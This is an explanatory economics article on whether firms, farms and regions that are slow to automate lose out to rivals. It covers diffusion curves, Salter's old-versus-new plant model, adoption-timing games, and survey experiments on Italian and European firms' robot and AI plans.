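# Competitive pressure to automate: are firms, farms and regions that lag outcompeted?

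## What counts as lagging in automation, and what counts as being outcompeted?

Automation means having a machine or program do a task that people did before. An old and common claim is that a firm, farm or region that keeps doing by hand what its rivals do by machine will lose its customers to them. Some writers go further and argue that competitive pressure will put machines in charge of essential systems, the services a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, food supply, ports, communications and financial markets. Economists have tested parts of these claims on factories, mills and farms, and more recently on companies that use AI.

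The strongest form of the claim is "automate or disappear". A recent example is *Robotisation is essential for the Dutch manufacturing industry* (2026), in which TNO Vector, part of the Dutch research organisation TNO, presents its study. According to the study's title, Dutch manufacturing "will disappear" without robots, but in the text TNO Vector describes factory closures only as a long-term possibility. It expects labour shortages to raise costs in the short term, and outdated production lines and a widening productivity gap in the medium term. A country could face rising costs for decades without its factories ever closing.

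The idea that laggards are outcompeted involves at least three claims that need different evidence: firms feel pressure to automate, laggards lose market share, and laggards disappear. The first is the easiest to show, because researchers can ask firms. In a survey by the robot maker ABB, described by Leggett (2026) in *ABB survey shows acceleration in robotics for auto manufacturers*, 31 percent named more investment in automation and robotics as a key response to rising costs and competition. This is evidence of what managers believe, collected by a company that sells robots, and managers can feel pressure from rivals who never take any business from them. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020), a paper on how workers change jobs, makes the second, stronger claim that "laggard firms are punished with shrinking market shares". Testing that claim requires comparing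 laggards' sales with those of their rivals. Testing the third requires following laggards over time to see whether they close.

### Adopters and laggards

Economists use the word "automation" more narrowly than most people do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) define it in *Automation and New Tasks* as capital replacing labour in tasks that labour used to do. In *Automation*, a review of the field, Restrepo (2023) gives welding robots, payroll software and threshing machines as examples, but excludes replacing a steam engine with an electric motor or a slow crane with a faster one. Those upgrades improve existing machinery without taking over tasks from workers. By this definition, a port with old cranes may well be behind its competitors without lagging in automation.

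An adopter is a firm, farm or region that has begun using a given automation technology. A laggard adopts it well after its competitors, or never. But many technologies have so few adopters that counting every non-adopter as a laggard would include almost everyone. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Technology Adoption*, used a census survey of American firms in all sectors and found that 2 percent used robots and 3.2 percent used AI in 2016–2018. Even among the largest 1 percent of firms in each industry, only about one in twenty used robots. Whether a firm lags therefore depends on who its actual competitors are and how far the technology has already spread among them.

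That spread usually follows an S-shaped curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again when few are left to convert. The classic case is Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed (and so not automation at all, though the pattern is the same). Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, gives the curve he fitted to each American district:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + b·t))

Here P is the share of corn land planted with the new seed, t is the time since the seed first took hold in the district, K is the ceiling that the share approaches, b is the speed of the spread and a sets the starting level. Parts of Iowa reached 10 percent in 1935, and parts of Alabama reached it only in 1949. By the calendar, the Alabama farmers lagged by fourteen years, but they couldn't plant the seed until someone sold a variety for their region. Breeders had to develop a separate variety for each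 region, and they started with the regions where the seed would pay best.

Industrial equipment spreads slowly too. Stokey describes Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, nearly all of which required heavy new equipment. The time until half of the larger firms had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. A firm that waited five years was ahead of most of its industry in some of these cases and among the last to adopt in others.

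How much producers lose by adopting late depends on why they are late. In the learning or "epidemic" account, which Hall and Khan (2003) set out, the technology would suit everyone equally, but people hear of it from their neighbours at different times. A laggard is uninformed and forgoes money every year. In the other account, producers differ, and the machine becomes profitable for some earlier than for others. Tractors seem to fit the reasoning of this second account. American farmers could buy them from 1910, but few did before 1920, and the spread took until about 1960. Stokey reviews research that attributes much of the delay to wages, which stayed roughly flat until the mid-1930s and then rose sharply, making a labour-saving machine worth its price. A farmer who still ploughed with horses in 1930 may therefore have been right that a tractor was not yet worth buying.

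### What can happen to a laggard

To be outcompeted is to lose sales, jobs or profit to rivals because of their lower cost or better product. The word "because" rules out a firm that shrinks in a recession, or whose owner retires. Within the definition there is still a wide range of outcomes, and some that fall outside it altogether:

- Lower profit. The laggard matches its rivals' prices, keeps its customers and earns less on each sale. Sales figures will show nothing wrong.
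- Lost market share. This can happen while sales rise, if the market grows faster than the firm does.
- Lost jobs. As a sign of defeat this one is treacherous, since adopters may cut jobs too.
- Takeover. The firm's name vanishes, but the plant may carry on, perhaps with the buyer's machines in it. Business registers can easily make this look like a closure.
- Exit, where the producer closes or leaves the market. This is the extreme case, and the one that "disappear" refers to.
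- Late catching up. The firm buys the machine after all, possibly a cheaper and better version, and the lost ground turns out to be temporary.
- Survival in a niche, such as small batches, custom work or repairs, where the machine does the job badly or customers will pay for something else.

The outcomes a study can find depend on its data. For example, *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) covers only French manufacturers that were active from 2010 to 2015, so it can show whether firms lost sales but not whether they went out of business.

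### How a rival's machines do damage

The most familiar way to be outcompeted is on price. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper on competition and automation, describes how a firm that automates more than its rivals can undercut them or expand its output. According to a formula in Restrepo's review, the adopter's sales rise, relative to those of firms that have not adopted, by roughly (ε − 1) times the percentage fall in its unit costs. Here ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the firm cuts its price by 1 percent.

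Suppose, for illustration, that labour makes up 40 percent of a firm's costs and a machine takes over a tenth of the work at a saving of 30 percent. Unit costs then fall by 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 1.2 percent. If the firm passes on the whole saving and buyers switch readily between suppliers (ε = 4), its sales rise by about 3.6 percent relative to its rivals. If buyers are more attached to their suppliers (ε = 2), the figure is 1.2 percent. Neither loss seems likely to put a rival without the machine out of business, but similar losses over many tasks and many years could.

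Quality and speed are harder to put into a formula. TNO Vector credits robots with better products and smaller margins of error, and fbtech.co.nz's *Robotics Growth Sharpens Challenge* (2026), a trade article for food and drink manufacturers, warns Pacific exporters of pressure on consistency, compliance and speed to market as well as on price. That warning is a forecast, without a count of lost orders behind it. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that Amazon has over a million robots in its 300 warehouses, and that pilots in coordinating these systems brought faster delivery and a 25 percent gain in efficiency. A small online shop could match Amazon's price and still lose the sale because its parcel arrives two days later, but Amazon's efficiency figures don't show whether many shops have lost sales that way.

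Rivals also compete for inputs such as labour and land. An adopter that gets more output from each worker can afford to pay more, and a laggard in the same town then has to match that pay or lose its staff. In farming, the scarce input is often land. A family that can work twice the acreage with a new machine will bid for the neighbour's field when it comes up for rent. Willard Cochrane's account of farming, the technology treadmill, adds pressure from falling crop prices.

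The rival that hurts a laggard may be a company that did not exist when the laggard decided to wait. Switching costs are what an existing producer must pay or give up to change technology, such as lost output while the line is stopped, retraining, and a building laid out for the old process. A company that starts from an empty site has none of these costs and can design everything around the machine.

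### When the firm wins and the town loses

A region's stake in automation is mostly jobs and wages, which it can lose even when the firm does well. The invented firm whose buyers switch readily is an example. Restrepo has a second formula, for employment, which subtracts the work that the machine has taken over from the gain in business. If the firm can substitute only modestly between tasks (an elasticity of 0.5), the extra sales raise its need for workers by about 4 percent, but the machine reduces it by 10 percent. The firm therefore takes business from its competitors while employing about 6 percent fewer workers.

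In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) compared American commuting zones, areas within which people both live and work. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. This result may not hold elsewhere. *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022), a paper on European regions, reports that studies for Europe do not find such job losses.

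Neither finding shows whether a town should want its factory to avoid automating, though. That depends on what happens to a factory without robots once factories elsewhere have them. A town might lose 6 percent of the jobs at a plant that automates, but all of them, some years later, at a plant that doesn't. Even if automating saves the other jobs, the worker whose task the machine takes over may still lose theirs.

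### Were the adopters already ahead?

The biggest obstacle to measuring whether firms that lag in automation are outcompeted is that firms do not buy machines at random. Imagine two furniture makers, Alder and Birch. Alder supplies a growing retail chain, and its sales rise by 6 percent a year. Birch sells to local shops and grows by 1 percent a year. After five years Alder can't keep up with its orders and buys a robot. Over the next five years its sales rise by 5 percent a year, while Birch's still rise by 1 percent. The retail contract explains both Alder's growth and its purchase of the robot, and Alder's lead in growth was slightly larger before the purchase. But anyone who looks only at the second period will see that the firm with the robot grew by 28 percent and the firm without it by 5 percent, and may conclude that Birch is losing because it has no robot.

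Adopters were already larger or more productive, so their later success is not all due to the machines. This selection effect appears to be large. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues took the American firms in their survey and traced the workplaces linked to them back to 1978. Among workplaces that opened between 1977 and 1984, those linked to later robot users started out 24.3 percent larger than the rest. They also grew faster through the 1980s and early 1990s, before robots had spread much in the United States. Once robots did spread, the lead in yearly job growth shrank from 0.8 to 0.4 percentage points, whereas it should have grown if robots had made these firms expand their workforce. However, the data do not show when each firm adopted robots, and they cover jobs rather than sales, which did rise among adopters.

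Researchers deal with selection in three main ways. The simplest is to compare how much Alder's growth changed when the robot arrived with how much Birch's changed over the same years. This removes any fixed difference between the two firms, but it fails if they were already on different paths, which is often the case. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, found that French robot importers had grown faster than other firms for five years before their first import.

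Matching similar firms solves part of this problem. Instead of comparing Alder with Birch, the researcher compares it with a furniture maker that had similar size, productivity and exports but bought no robot. *Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) uses a version of this method for Spanish manufacturers. It combines a before-and-after comparison with weights that count a non-adopter more heavily the more it resembles the adopters. Matching can't account for differences missing from the data. If Alder's manager knew that the retail chain was about to double its orders, for example, the data would not show it.

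The third way is to look for an outside cause of adoption, something that pushes a firm towards robots and has no other connection with its fortunes. Bonfiglioli and colleagues used the jobs that firms had in 1994, before the period they studied. They counted a firm as exposed if many of its workers did replaceable tasks and its industry was well suited to robots. In the plain comparison, robot importers had gained jobs, but the more exposed firms, which were more prone to adopt robots, had cut more jobs than others. This method depends on exposure having no effect on a firm except through robots. A firm full of routine assembly work may also be vulnerable to cheap imports, and the method would then attribute the damage from imports to robots.

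Even after a perfect correction for selection, the size of the gap between adopters and non-adopters doesn't by itself show whether the non-adopters lost business. Suppose Alder's robot wins it a million euros of orders. If they come from new customers, the gap between Alder and Birch grows by a million and Birch is no worse off. If they come from Birch, which economists call business stealing, the gap grows by two million, because Alder gains a million and Birch loses a million. To tell the two cases apart, one has to compare non-adopters whose rivals bought robots with non-adopters whose rivals did not.

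Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo measure a firm's exposure to competition from robot users by how far its sales overlap with theirs. A firm that makes 70 percent of its sales in a line of business where robot users hold 30 percent of the market, and the rest where they hold none, scores 0.21. Comparing high and low scorers within the same main industry comes closest to testing whether rivals' robots take business from a firm that lags. The test is imperfect because robot users tend to be the biggest firms in their trade, and competing with big firms may hurt a small firm for other reasons.

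## When must a firm copy a rival's machines, and when can it wait?

Factories with old equipment often compete for years with newly equipped factories that make the same product. In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), the economist W. E. G. Salter explained how this happens using sunk cost, which is money that an owner has already spent on equipment and cannot recover by selling it.

### Old plant and new plant

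Førsund and Hjalmarsson (2008), in *Dynamic Analysis of Structural Change and Productivity Measurement*, restate Salter's rule. A new plant is worth building only if the price of its output will cover both its operating costs (labour, energy and materials) and the yearly cost of its capital. An existing plant is worth running as long as the price covers its operating costs alone, because the owner has already paid for the plant and can't recover that money by closing it.

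Suppose an old plant costs 80 a unit to run, and a plant with the new technique costs 90 in all, 60 for running it and 30 for capital. If the price rises above 90, newcomers build plants and their output pushes it back down. Below 90 nobody builds. Entry thus holds the price at 90, where the new plant breaks even and the old one earns 10 a unit above its running cost, so both survive. The old plant's owner would be worse off copying the newcomer, because that would replace a running cost of 80 with a total cost of 90.

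If the technique improves so that a new plant costs 75 per unit, 50 to run and 25 for capital, newcomers build until the price falls to 75. The old plant, which costs 80 to run, then loses 5 on every unit and closes. Its owner could have saved the business by re-equipping, because the new plant's total cost is lower than the old plant's running cost. Even an owner who never compares the two cannot put off the decision for long. As Zakariah Ab. Rashid points out in *Costs of Production and Labour Productivity* (1991), the total cost of the newest plants sets the price, which limits how long an owner can delay.

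The firm that built at 90 also loses money. It still covers its running cost of 60, so it stays open, but it recovers only half of its capital cost. Førsund and Hjalmarsson think such disappointing returns may be typical of capital-intensive industries in which firms invest without coordinating, because the new capacity lowers the price. They add that a plant can cover its running costs and still fail to service its debts. Its owner may then go bankrupt while the plant keeps producing under a new owner.

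Rising wages can close an old plant without any new invention. If labour makes up 50 of the old plant's original running cost of 80 and 20 of the new plant's total cost of 90, a 40 percent wage rise brings the old plant's running cost to 100 and the new plant's total cost to 98. Zakariah Ab. Rashid's own data come from Malaysia, where wages roughly doubled between 1978 and 1987 while materials prices rose by about 30 percent. He found that the technology in use in 1978 generally cost more per unit and needed more labour than that of 1983. His data are averages for whole industries, so they don't show which plants closed.

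Newcomers and existing producers can reasonably make opposite choices about the same machine. Karshenas and Stoneman, in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects in the Diffusion of New Process Technologies*, write the two decisions as

existing producer replaces its machine if: π − π* ≥ rP

newcomer picks the new machine if: π − rP > π* − rP*

where π is the yearly profit before capital costs with the new machine, π* the same with the old one, P and P* are the prices of the two machines, and r is the interest rate. The existing producer needs enough extra profit to cover the whole capital cost of the new machine. The newcomer has to pay for some machine anyway, so it only needs to cover the difference. In the example, suppose an old machine would cost a newcomer 25 a unit in capital. The old technique would then cost it 105 in all, and it picks the new one at 90, while the existing producer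 sensibly carries on at 80. That protection lasts until the old machine wears out, when its owner faces the newcomer's choice.

Salter's rule simplifies how real factories work. Førsund and Hjalmarsson assume in their formal version that a plant runs at full capacity until it closes, costs nothing to maintain, has no scrap value and never improves without new equipment. A factory may close earlier than the rule implies if a housing developer wants its land, or later if its workers keep finding small savings.

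### Why size matters

A machine with a fixed annual cost is cheaper per unit for a firm that produces more. Suppose the new machine in the example costs 300,000 a year. A firm that makes 10,000 units a year pays 30 a unit for the machine, and the running cost of 60 brings the total to 90, as before. A firm that makes 20,000 units pays 15 a unit for the machine, for a total of 75. An existing producer with a running cost of 80 saves money by switching to the new machine only if it makes more than 15,000 units a year.

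If large producers can supply the whole market at 75, the firm with 10,000 units can't cover its running cost of 80. Buying the machine would raise its total cost to 90, so it shouldn't automate. It has to grow, merge, find customers who will pay more, or close.

Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Gaining Steam*, build thresholds of this kind into a model of American mills, which could run on water power or on steam engines, which cost more to buy but less to run. With the numbers used here, a newcomer would choose the new machine above about 6,700 units, and an existing producer only above 15,000. Producers between those sizes who already own the old machine are "locked in", meaning that they keep it but would have bought the new one had they started later. Below 6,700 units even newcomers choose the old machine, and some of them later grow but are reluctant to scrap a machine that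 still works. Because these newcomers keep adopting it, the old technology can survive long after its original users have gone.

That result depends on high fixed costs. When Hornbeck and colleagues simulated a new technology with low fixed costs, it spread quickly even though switching was just as expensive, because small new firms used it from the start. Software rented by the month may be closer to this case than a robot line is.

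Some evidence suggests that a firm's size affects when it adopts new technology. In her survey *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, Hoppe (2002) reports that Rose and Joskow found smaller American electric utilities adopted new technologies more slowly. Cost per unit may explain this, as may large firms' greater ability to bear a failure.

### What a firm gains by waiting

A machine can be well worth its price and still be a bad purchase this year. Suppose it costs 1 million, saves 120,000 a year and lasts indefinitely, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The savings are worth 2.4 million in today's money. But if the price will drop to 900,000 next year, a firm that waits saves 100,000 on the machine and 50,000 in interest, and gives up only 120,000. It should wait. If it then expects a further drop of only 50,000, another year's delay would save it 95,000 and cost it 120,000, so it should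 buy. Karshenas and Stoneman's condition for buying, leaving rivals aside, is roughly

g ≥ rP + d

where g is the yearly saving, P the machine's price today, r the interest rate and d the fall in price that the firm expects over the coming year.

Firms also wait because they don't know whether the machine will work for them. Hoppe describes a 1982 model by Jensen in which a firm starts with a guess, revises it with each piece of news, and buys once its confidence passes a threshold. If the news is free, the firm eventually adopts any machine worth having, though a run of misleading good news can lead it to buy a bad one. If the firm has to pay for news, it may permanently give up on a good machine.

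The cheapest way for a firm to find out whether a new technology is any good is to watch another firm try it. In a model by Mariotti that Hoppe also covers, the first adopter's experience reveals this to everyone, so each firm would like another to go first, and possibly none ever does.

American steelmakers waited years to adopt the basic oxygen furnace, a faster way of making steel developed in 1949. The furnace was better machinery rather than automation in the strict sense, but the decision to buy is similar. According to Hoppe, the first major American producer adopted it only in 1964, and it accounted for 12.2 percent of the country's steel capacity in 1968 and 80 percent by 1980. She reports one explanation, that firms were holding out for a more advanced version. We can't tell from the dates alone whether waiting was good judgement or complacency.

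### Racing a rival

So far, lagging firms have been hurt only through the price of the product, and no firm has had to consider what a particular competitor will do. In *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum analysed an industry of two identical firms that must each consider what the other will do. Suppose that each earns 10 a year before either has the machine. If one buys it, the buyer earns 16 and its rival 7. If both have it, each earns 11.

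Going first adds 6 a year to a firm's profit (from 10 to 16), and following adds 4 (from 7 to 11). The machine gets cheaper over time, as before, so one firm buys when a further year's delay would save it less than 6, and the other waits until a year's delay would save it less than 4. The two adopt years apart even though they are identical and fully informed. Until the follower buys, its rival's machine reduces its profit by 3 a year, but waiting is still its best choice. Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, showed that adoption stays staggered in this way however many firms there are.

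In this model a rival's purchase makes the machine less attractive to a firm, since buying now adds 4 to its profit instead of 6. People who say that firms must copy their competitors usually mean the opposite. The result depends on how much profit the laggard loses. If its profit fell to 3 rather than 7, following would add 8, more than going first, and one firm's adoption would make adoption more attractive to its rival, which economists call strategic complementarity. By assumption, a laggard always earns something, so the model can't be used to predict that laggards will go out of business.

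Reinganum has the firms commit to their dates in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let them react to each other. If one firm plans to buy at the date that would suit a leader best, its rival does better by buying slightly earlier. The first firm can then do better by moving earlier still. This continues until leading is worth no more than following, so the leader buys too early and at too high a price. This waste arises even without the further loss that firms may cause one another when the workers they lay off have less to spend.

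Adopting a machine early to forestall a rival (pre-emption) brings forward the date of the industry's first purchase, but the follower still buys when it would have without the race. If there is little to gain from being first, both firms may wait and adopt late together.

Firms also race less when they are unsure about the machine or their rival. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, found that when firms are unsure of each other's ability to innovate, racing to adopt first no longer uses up the whole gain. In one of Hoppe's own models, firms race if the machine is likely enough to work, but if it is less likely to work, each waits for the other to test it. A slightly lower chance of success can leave both firms better off, because they stop racing.

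There is little evidence that firms actually adopt machines early to pre-empt rivals. Hoppe cites a study by Genesove of American daily newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses in the 1960s. Where one of two local papers had gone out of business, the survivor was less likely to buy one. This fits the theory, since a paper with no rival has nobody to pre-empt, but a town that has lost a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest in a press.

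Karshenas and Stoneman tried to separate the reasons why some firms adopt a technology before others. To the familiar explanations, differences between producers (rank effects) and learning from one another (epidemic effects), they added two more. Stock effects arise because each additional adopter lowers the product's price and so reduces the next adopter's gain. Order effects arise because early adopters take the best sites or the skilled workers. Karshenas and Stoneman applied the model to computer-controlled machine tools in British engineering, estimating how likely a firm that had not yet adopted was to do so at any given time. In the version published in 1993, they reported strong evidence for rank and epidemic effects but little for stock or order effects, the two on which the models of rivalry depend.

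This seriously weakens those models, but it doesn't show that firms ignored their competitors. Karshenas and Stoneman note that the epidemic effect in economists' models may include pressure from competition and imitation as well as the spread of information. In these data, a manager who bought the tools because other firms were buying them can't be distinguished from one who learned about the tools from those firms. *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects of Technology Adoption* (2009) describes a long and mostly unsuccessful search for stock and order effects in other industries, then reports some evidence of them from banks' overdraft programmes.

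### When competition discourages the laggard

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argue in *Competition and Innovation* that whether tougher competition pushes a firm to modernise depends on how far behind the firm is. A firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit before and after it innovates, and competition affects both profits.

In an invented example, two firms with equally good technology each earn 10 under mild competition, and one that gets ahead earns 16. Under fierce competition, each earns 2 while they are level, and one that gets ahead earns 14. Fierce competition doubles the gain from getting ahead, from 6 to 12, because it reduces the profits of level firms more than those of a leader. A firm that is already behind invests to draw level. If it earns 3 under mild competition and nothing under fierce competition, catching up is worth 7 in the mild case but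 only 2 in the fierce one. A laggard may therefore stop investing because its market has become more competitive.

Across a whole economy, this reasoning implies that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U. When competition is weak, more industries have evenly matched firms, which innovate more as competition grows. Innovation falls with further competition once it is already strong, because more industries then consist of a leader and a discouraged follower. Aghion and colleagues looked for this pattern among 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked where the average margin, after capital costs, was about 5 percent of sales, close to the middle of the sample.

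Innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, so they also used outside changes in competition, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve. The curve appeared again when they measured research spending instead of patents, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. They also found that the technological gap between leaders and followers was wider in more competitive industries, as their model implies.

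The reasoning about profits before and after should also apply to buying machines, but these data do not test that, because patents record inventions, not purchases.

### Fast elimination, slow decline or coexistence

A lagging firm will go out of business quickly only if the total cost of a new plant, including building it, is lower than the running cost of an old one (75 against 80, for example). Newcomers or firms that have already automated must also be able to add capacity fast enough to bring the price down, and customers must be willing to switch. Even then, the lagging firm can survive by buying the new machines, unless it is too small to spread their cost, cannot borrow, or is so far behind that catching up would earn it almost nothing.

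An old plant should decline slowly when the new technique's total cost (say, 90 a unit) lies between the cost of running the old plant (80) and the cost of building another like it (105). The owner keeps the plant going but never renews it. It closes when it needs an overhaul that costs more than 10 a unit, or when higher wages push its running cost above 90. This may happen long after the rival's machine arrived, so a researcher who follows the plant for only five years could easily miss the connection.

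Old and new techniques can coexist for much longer if something keeps the price up or the old technique cheap. Patents or licences may keep prices up by keeping newcomers out. For some producers, low wages or free water power keep the old technique cheap. Others sell too little to ever recover the cost of the machine, and as long as new firms keep starting out at that size, some will keep choosing the old technique.

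## Do firms automate because their rivals do?

Competing firms often buy the same machine within a few years of each other, but not necessarily because they are imitating each other. Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two furniture makers, both order a robot in the same spring. Birch may have been reacting to news of Alder's order. Or both may have been responding to a new tax credit for robots or a rise in local wages, and would have bought one even without a rival. Even if one firm did influence the other, we couldn't tell which from the dates of the orders.

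Researchers can adjust for wages and tax credits, but not for influences they don't observe, such as a persuasive salesman who visited two rival firms in the same week. An experiment avoids this problem. Researchers can tell a random half of firms how many of their rivals have robots, even though they can't make a random half of an industry buy them. On average, the two halves face the same wages, subsidies and other outside influences. If their plans then differ by more than chance would explain, the information must be the reason.

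### Telling firms about their rivals

In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment within the Bank of Italy's yearly survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,000 firms guessed what share of companies of similar size in their sector used robots, AI or both. Half of them then saw a figure from the previous year's survey. Finally, every firm forecast how many of its competitors would use these technologies by 2027 and stated its own plans.

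Firms' guesses were too low by 24.6 percentage points on average, and only about 5 percent of firms guessed noticeably too high. Most respondents could correct their guess after seeing the answer, so these numbers come from the half that never saw it. Part of the gap may not be ignorance, because the question was about firms already using the technologies, whereas the survey figure also included firms that planned to adopt them by the end of 2024. Still, the gap is large, and it matters for the claim that firms feel pressure to automate, because a manager who doesn't know about a rival's robot feels no pressure from it, although he may still lose customers because of it.

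The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected to adopt from 19.3 to 27.4 percent. It also raised the share of firms planning to use robots themselves by 2027 from 37.6 to 44.3 percent, or roughly 0.8 points for each extra point of expected adoption by rivals. Cullen and colleagues refined this estimate by using the error in each firm's initial guess, since a firm that had guessed correctly learned nothing new. Their estimate is 0.704, which suggests strategic complementarity, meaning that firms are more likely to automate when they expect their rivals to.

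Taken literally, a response of 0.7 would more than triple a subsidy's initial effect on adoption. If the subsidy led 1 percent of firms to buy robots, their rivals' reactions would add 0.7 percentage points, the reactions to those another 0.5, and so on, to a total of about 3.4 points. The real effect is probably much smaller, because firms in the survey had failed to notice much of the adoption around them. Some firms will also probably not buy the robots they plan to. In the uninformed half, 23 percent of firms had robots and 38 percent expected to have them by 2027, even though robot use had been growing only modestly.

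The robot result may be a fluke. If the information had no effect, a difference as large as 6.7 points would occur about 3 percent of the time, and the researchers looked at three technologies (robots and two kinds of AI). *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025) states that they registered the trial only after analysing the first round of answers, so there is no public record that they had singled out robots beforehand. But the estimate of 0.704 is three and a half times its standard error, which would be unusual by chance. Plans also rose more among the firms that had underestimated their rivals most (11.2 points) than among the rest (3.4 points), as expected if the information were responsible, though the difference between the two groups is uncertain. The registration includes a follow-up about a year later to find out which firms actually adopted the technologies.

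### Starting with AI and spending more on it

The same information had no significant effect on Italian firms' plans for AI. Plans to use predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data, rose by 2.1 points, and plans to use generative AI, which produces text or images, fell by 0.2. These estimates are imprecise, and increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI remain plausible.

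Cullen and colleagues suggest two explanations. About half of the uninformed firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase. Firms may also find a competitor's robots more alarming than its AI, because most firms that use AI are still experimenting with it. The second explanation is a little doubtful, since the firms saw one combined figure for robots and AI and had to guess which their rivals were using.

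A second experiment did find an effect on planned AI investment. For *Innovation without Borders?* (2026), Baumann, Cullen and colleagues surveyed about 3,300 firms in twelve European Union countries in late 2025, mostly by telephone. They told half the firms what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. The informed firms then planned to put 10.1 percent of their investment over the next twelve months into AI, compared with 8.3 percent for the others. A firm raised AI's share of its own investment by 0.570 percentage points for each extra percentage point in the share of domestic peers it expected to invest in AI.

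The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured different outcomes. The Italian firms said whether they would use AI at all by 2027, while the firms in the second experiment said how much of their investment would go to it. An increase in AI's share from 5 to 10 percent would count in the second experiment but not in the first. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether firms in their own data planned to invest anything in AI, the estimate was 0.544 with a standard error of 0.392, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. So neither experiment shows that firms start using AI because they hear that their rivals have. The second experiment also took place at least half a year later, and its firms heard a figure for AI alone.

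Among firms that already used AI, the estimated response to information about domestic peers was 0.561, and fairly precise. Among firms that did not, the information had no detectable effect on planned spending, though the estimate is too noisy to rule one out. If this pattern holds, hearing about rivals leads firms that already use AI to invest more but doesn't prompt the others to start, so the gap between them grows.

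Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, studied what German firms did as well as what they planned. He told them about documented productivity gains from AI and about adoption rates in their industry, then followed them over time. The information made firms more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity. Where the respondent had real authority over decisions, this shift made the firm more likely to have adopted AI a year later. But the firms had changed their minds about whether AI works, which need not have anything to do with fear of a competitor.

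### Fear or learning?

A firm may buy robots after its rivals do because it fears losing customers to them, or because it takes their purchases as evidence that robots are worth buying. Only the first reason fits the claim that competition forces firms to automate, since a firm could learn that robots are worth buying from a company it doesn't compete with.

Cullen and colleagues tried to separate learning from fear of rivals by comparing markets. A monopolist can learn from other firms but has no rival to fear, so they reasoned that fear should matter less in markets that a few firms dominate. Among Italian firms planning robots, the response was 0.734 in more concentrated markets and 0.567 in less concentrated ones. The difference is well within the margin of error, but they take the response in concentrated markets as a sign that learning plays some part. For AI, Baumann and colleagues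 found the opposite pattern, with responses of 0.418 in more concentrated markets and 0.803 in less concentrated ones. They treat the second number with caution because the information did not shift beliefs in that group in a way that allows a reliable estimate.

Market concentration may be a poor measure of how much a firm has to fear from its rivals. In the models of racing firms by Reinganum and by Fudenberg and Tirole, two competitors can each take a large share of the other's profit. A firm with one big rival may have more to fear from that rival's new machine than a firm with two hundred small rivals, even though its market would count as highly concentrated.

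Firms' pricing decisions may be more revealing. When Menkhoff told German firms how many of their competitors used AI, those that already used it cut their prices. This looks like competition, since a firm that thought it was ahead learns that it isn't and accepts a lower margin. Firms without AI, however, became more optimistic about their business. Fear doesn't easily explain that, but it makes sense if they took the figure as a sign that AI is profitable and that they would soon benefit too. They may have been too optimistic, given that their competitors were cutting prices.

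Firms in some markets may feel little competitive threat. Cullen and colleagues cite an experiment by Abebe and colleagues (2025), *Competition and Management Upgrading*, on whether competition affects how much Ethiopian firms invest in management training. The firms did not feel threatened by competition. Training managers is a different decision from buying machines, and an Ethiopian workshop is very different from an Italian car-parts factory, but the result is a reason not to assume that competitive pressure is the same in every market.

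### Rivals in other countries

In the experiment on AI investment, firms planned to spend more in response to peers in their own country, but not in response to peers in Germany, France and Italy. The estimate for these foreign peers was −0.224, which is not significantly different from zero but is clearly lower than the 0.570 for domestic peers. Firms still raised their forecasts for the three countries when they heard the foreign figure, and also used it to predict what would happen at home.

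Before hearing any figures, firms guessed on average that 16 percent of similar companies at home had invested in AI, compared with 21 percent in Germany, France and Italy. The actual shares were similar, but firms tended to believe that their own country was behind. Learning that foreign firms were investing even more than they had thought did not significantly change their plans. Over a third of the firms were themselves in one of those three countries, so the figure was not entirely foreign to them, but it had no significant effect in the other nine countries either.

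Talk of an AI race between countries often assumes that companies in one country will invest because companies in another are pulling ahead. Within Europe, at least, firms don't seem to behave that way. A builder in Portugal doesn't compete with a builder in Bavaria, and may doubt that what works there would work for him. If countries do race, the cause must be something else, such as government subsidies for investment or imports that take sales from domestic producers. However, the firms heard nothing about the United States or China, and might have reacted differently if they had.

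Distance seems to matter for other technologies too. *The Spatial Diffusion of Technology* reports that technologies spread more slowly to countries far from the leading adopters, though this disadvantage fades with time. The study's explanation is that people learn about a technology from those they interact with, who mostly live nearby.

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, studied European firms as imports from China grew in the late 1990s and 2000s. Firms more exposed to these imports took out more patents, used more computers per worker and became more productive. Jobs also moved towards the technologically stronger firms, and the weaker ones were more likely to close. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, found the opposite for patents in the United States. American firms facing more competition from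 Chinese imports lost sales and profits, spent less on research and patented less. The fall in patents was larger among firms that were already less profitable.

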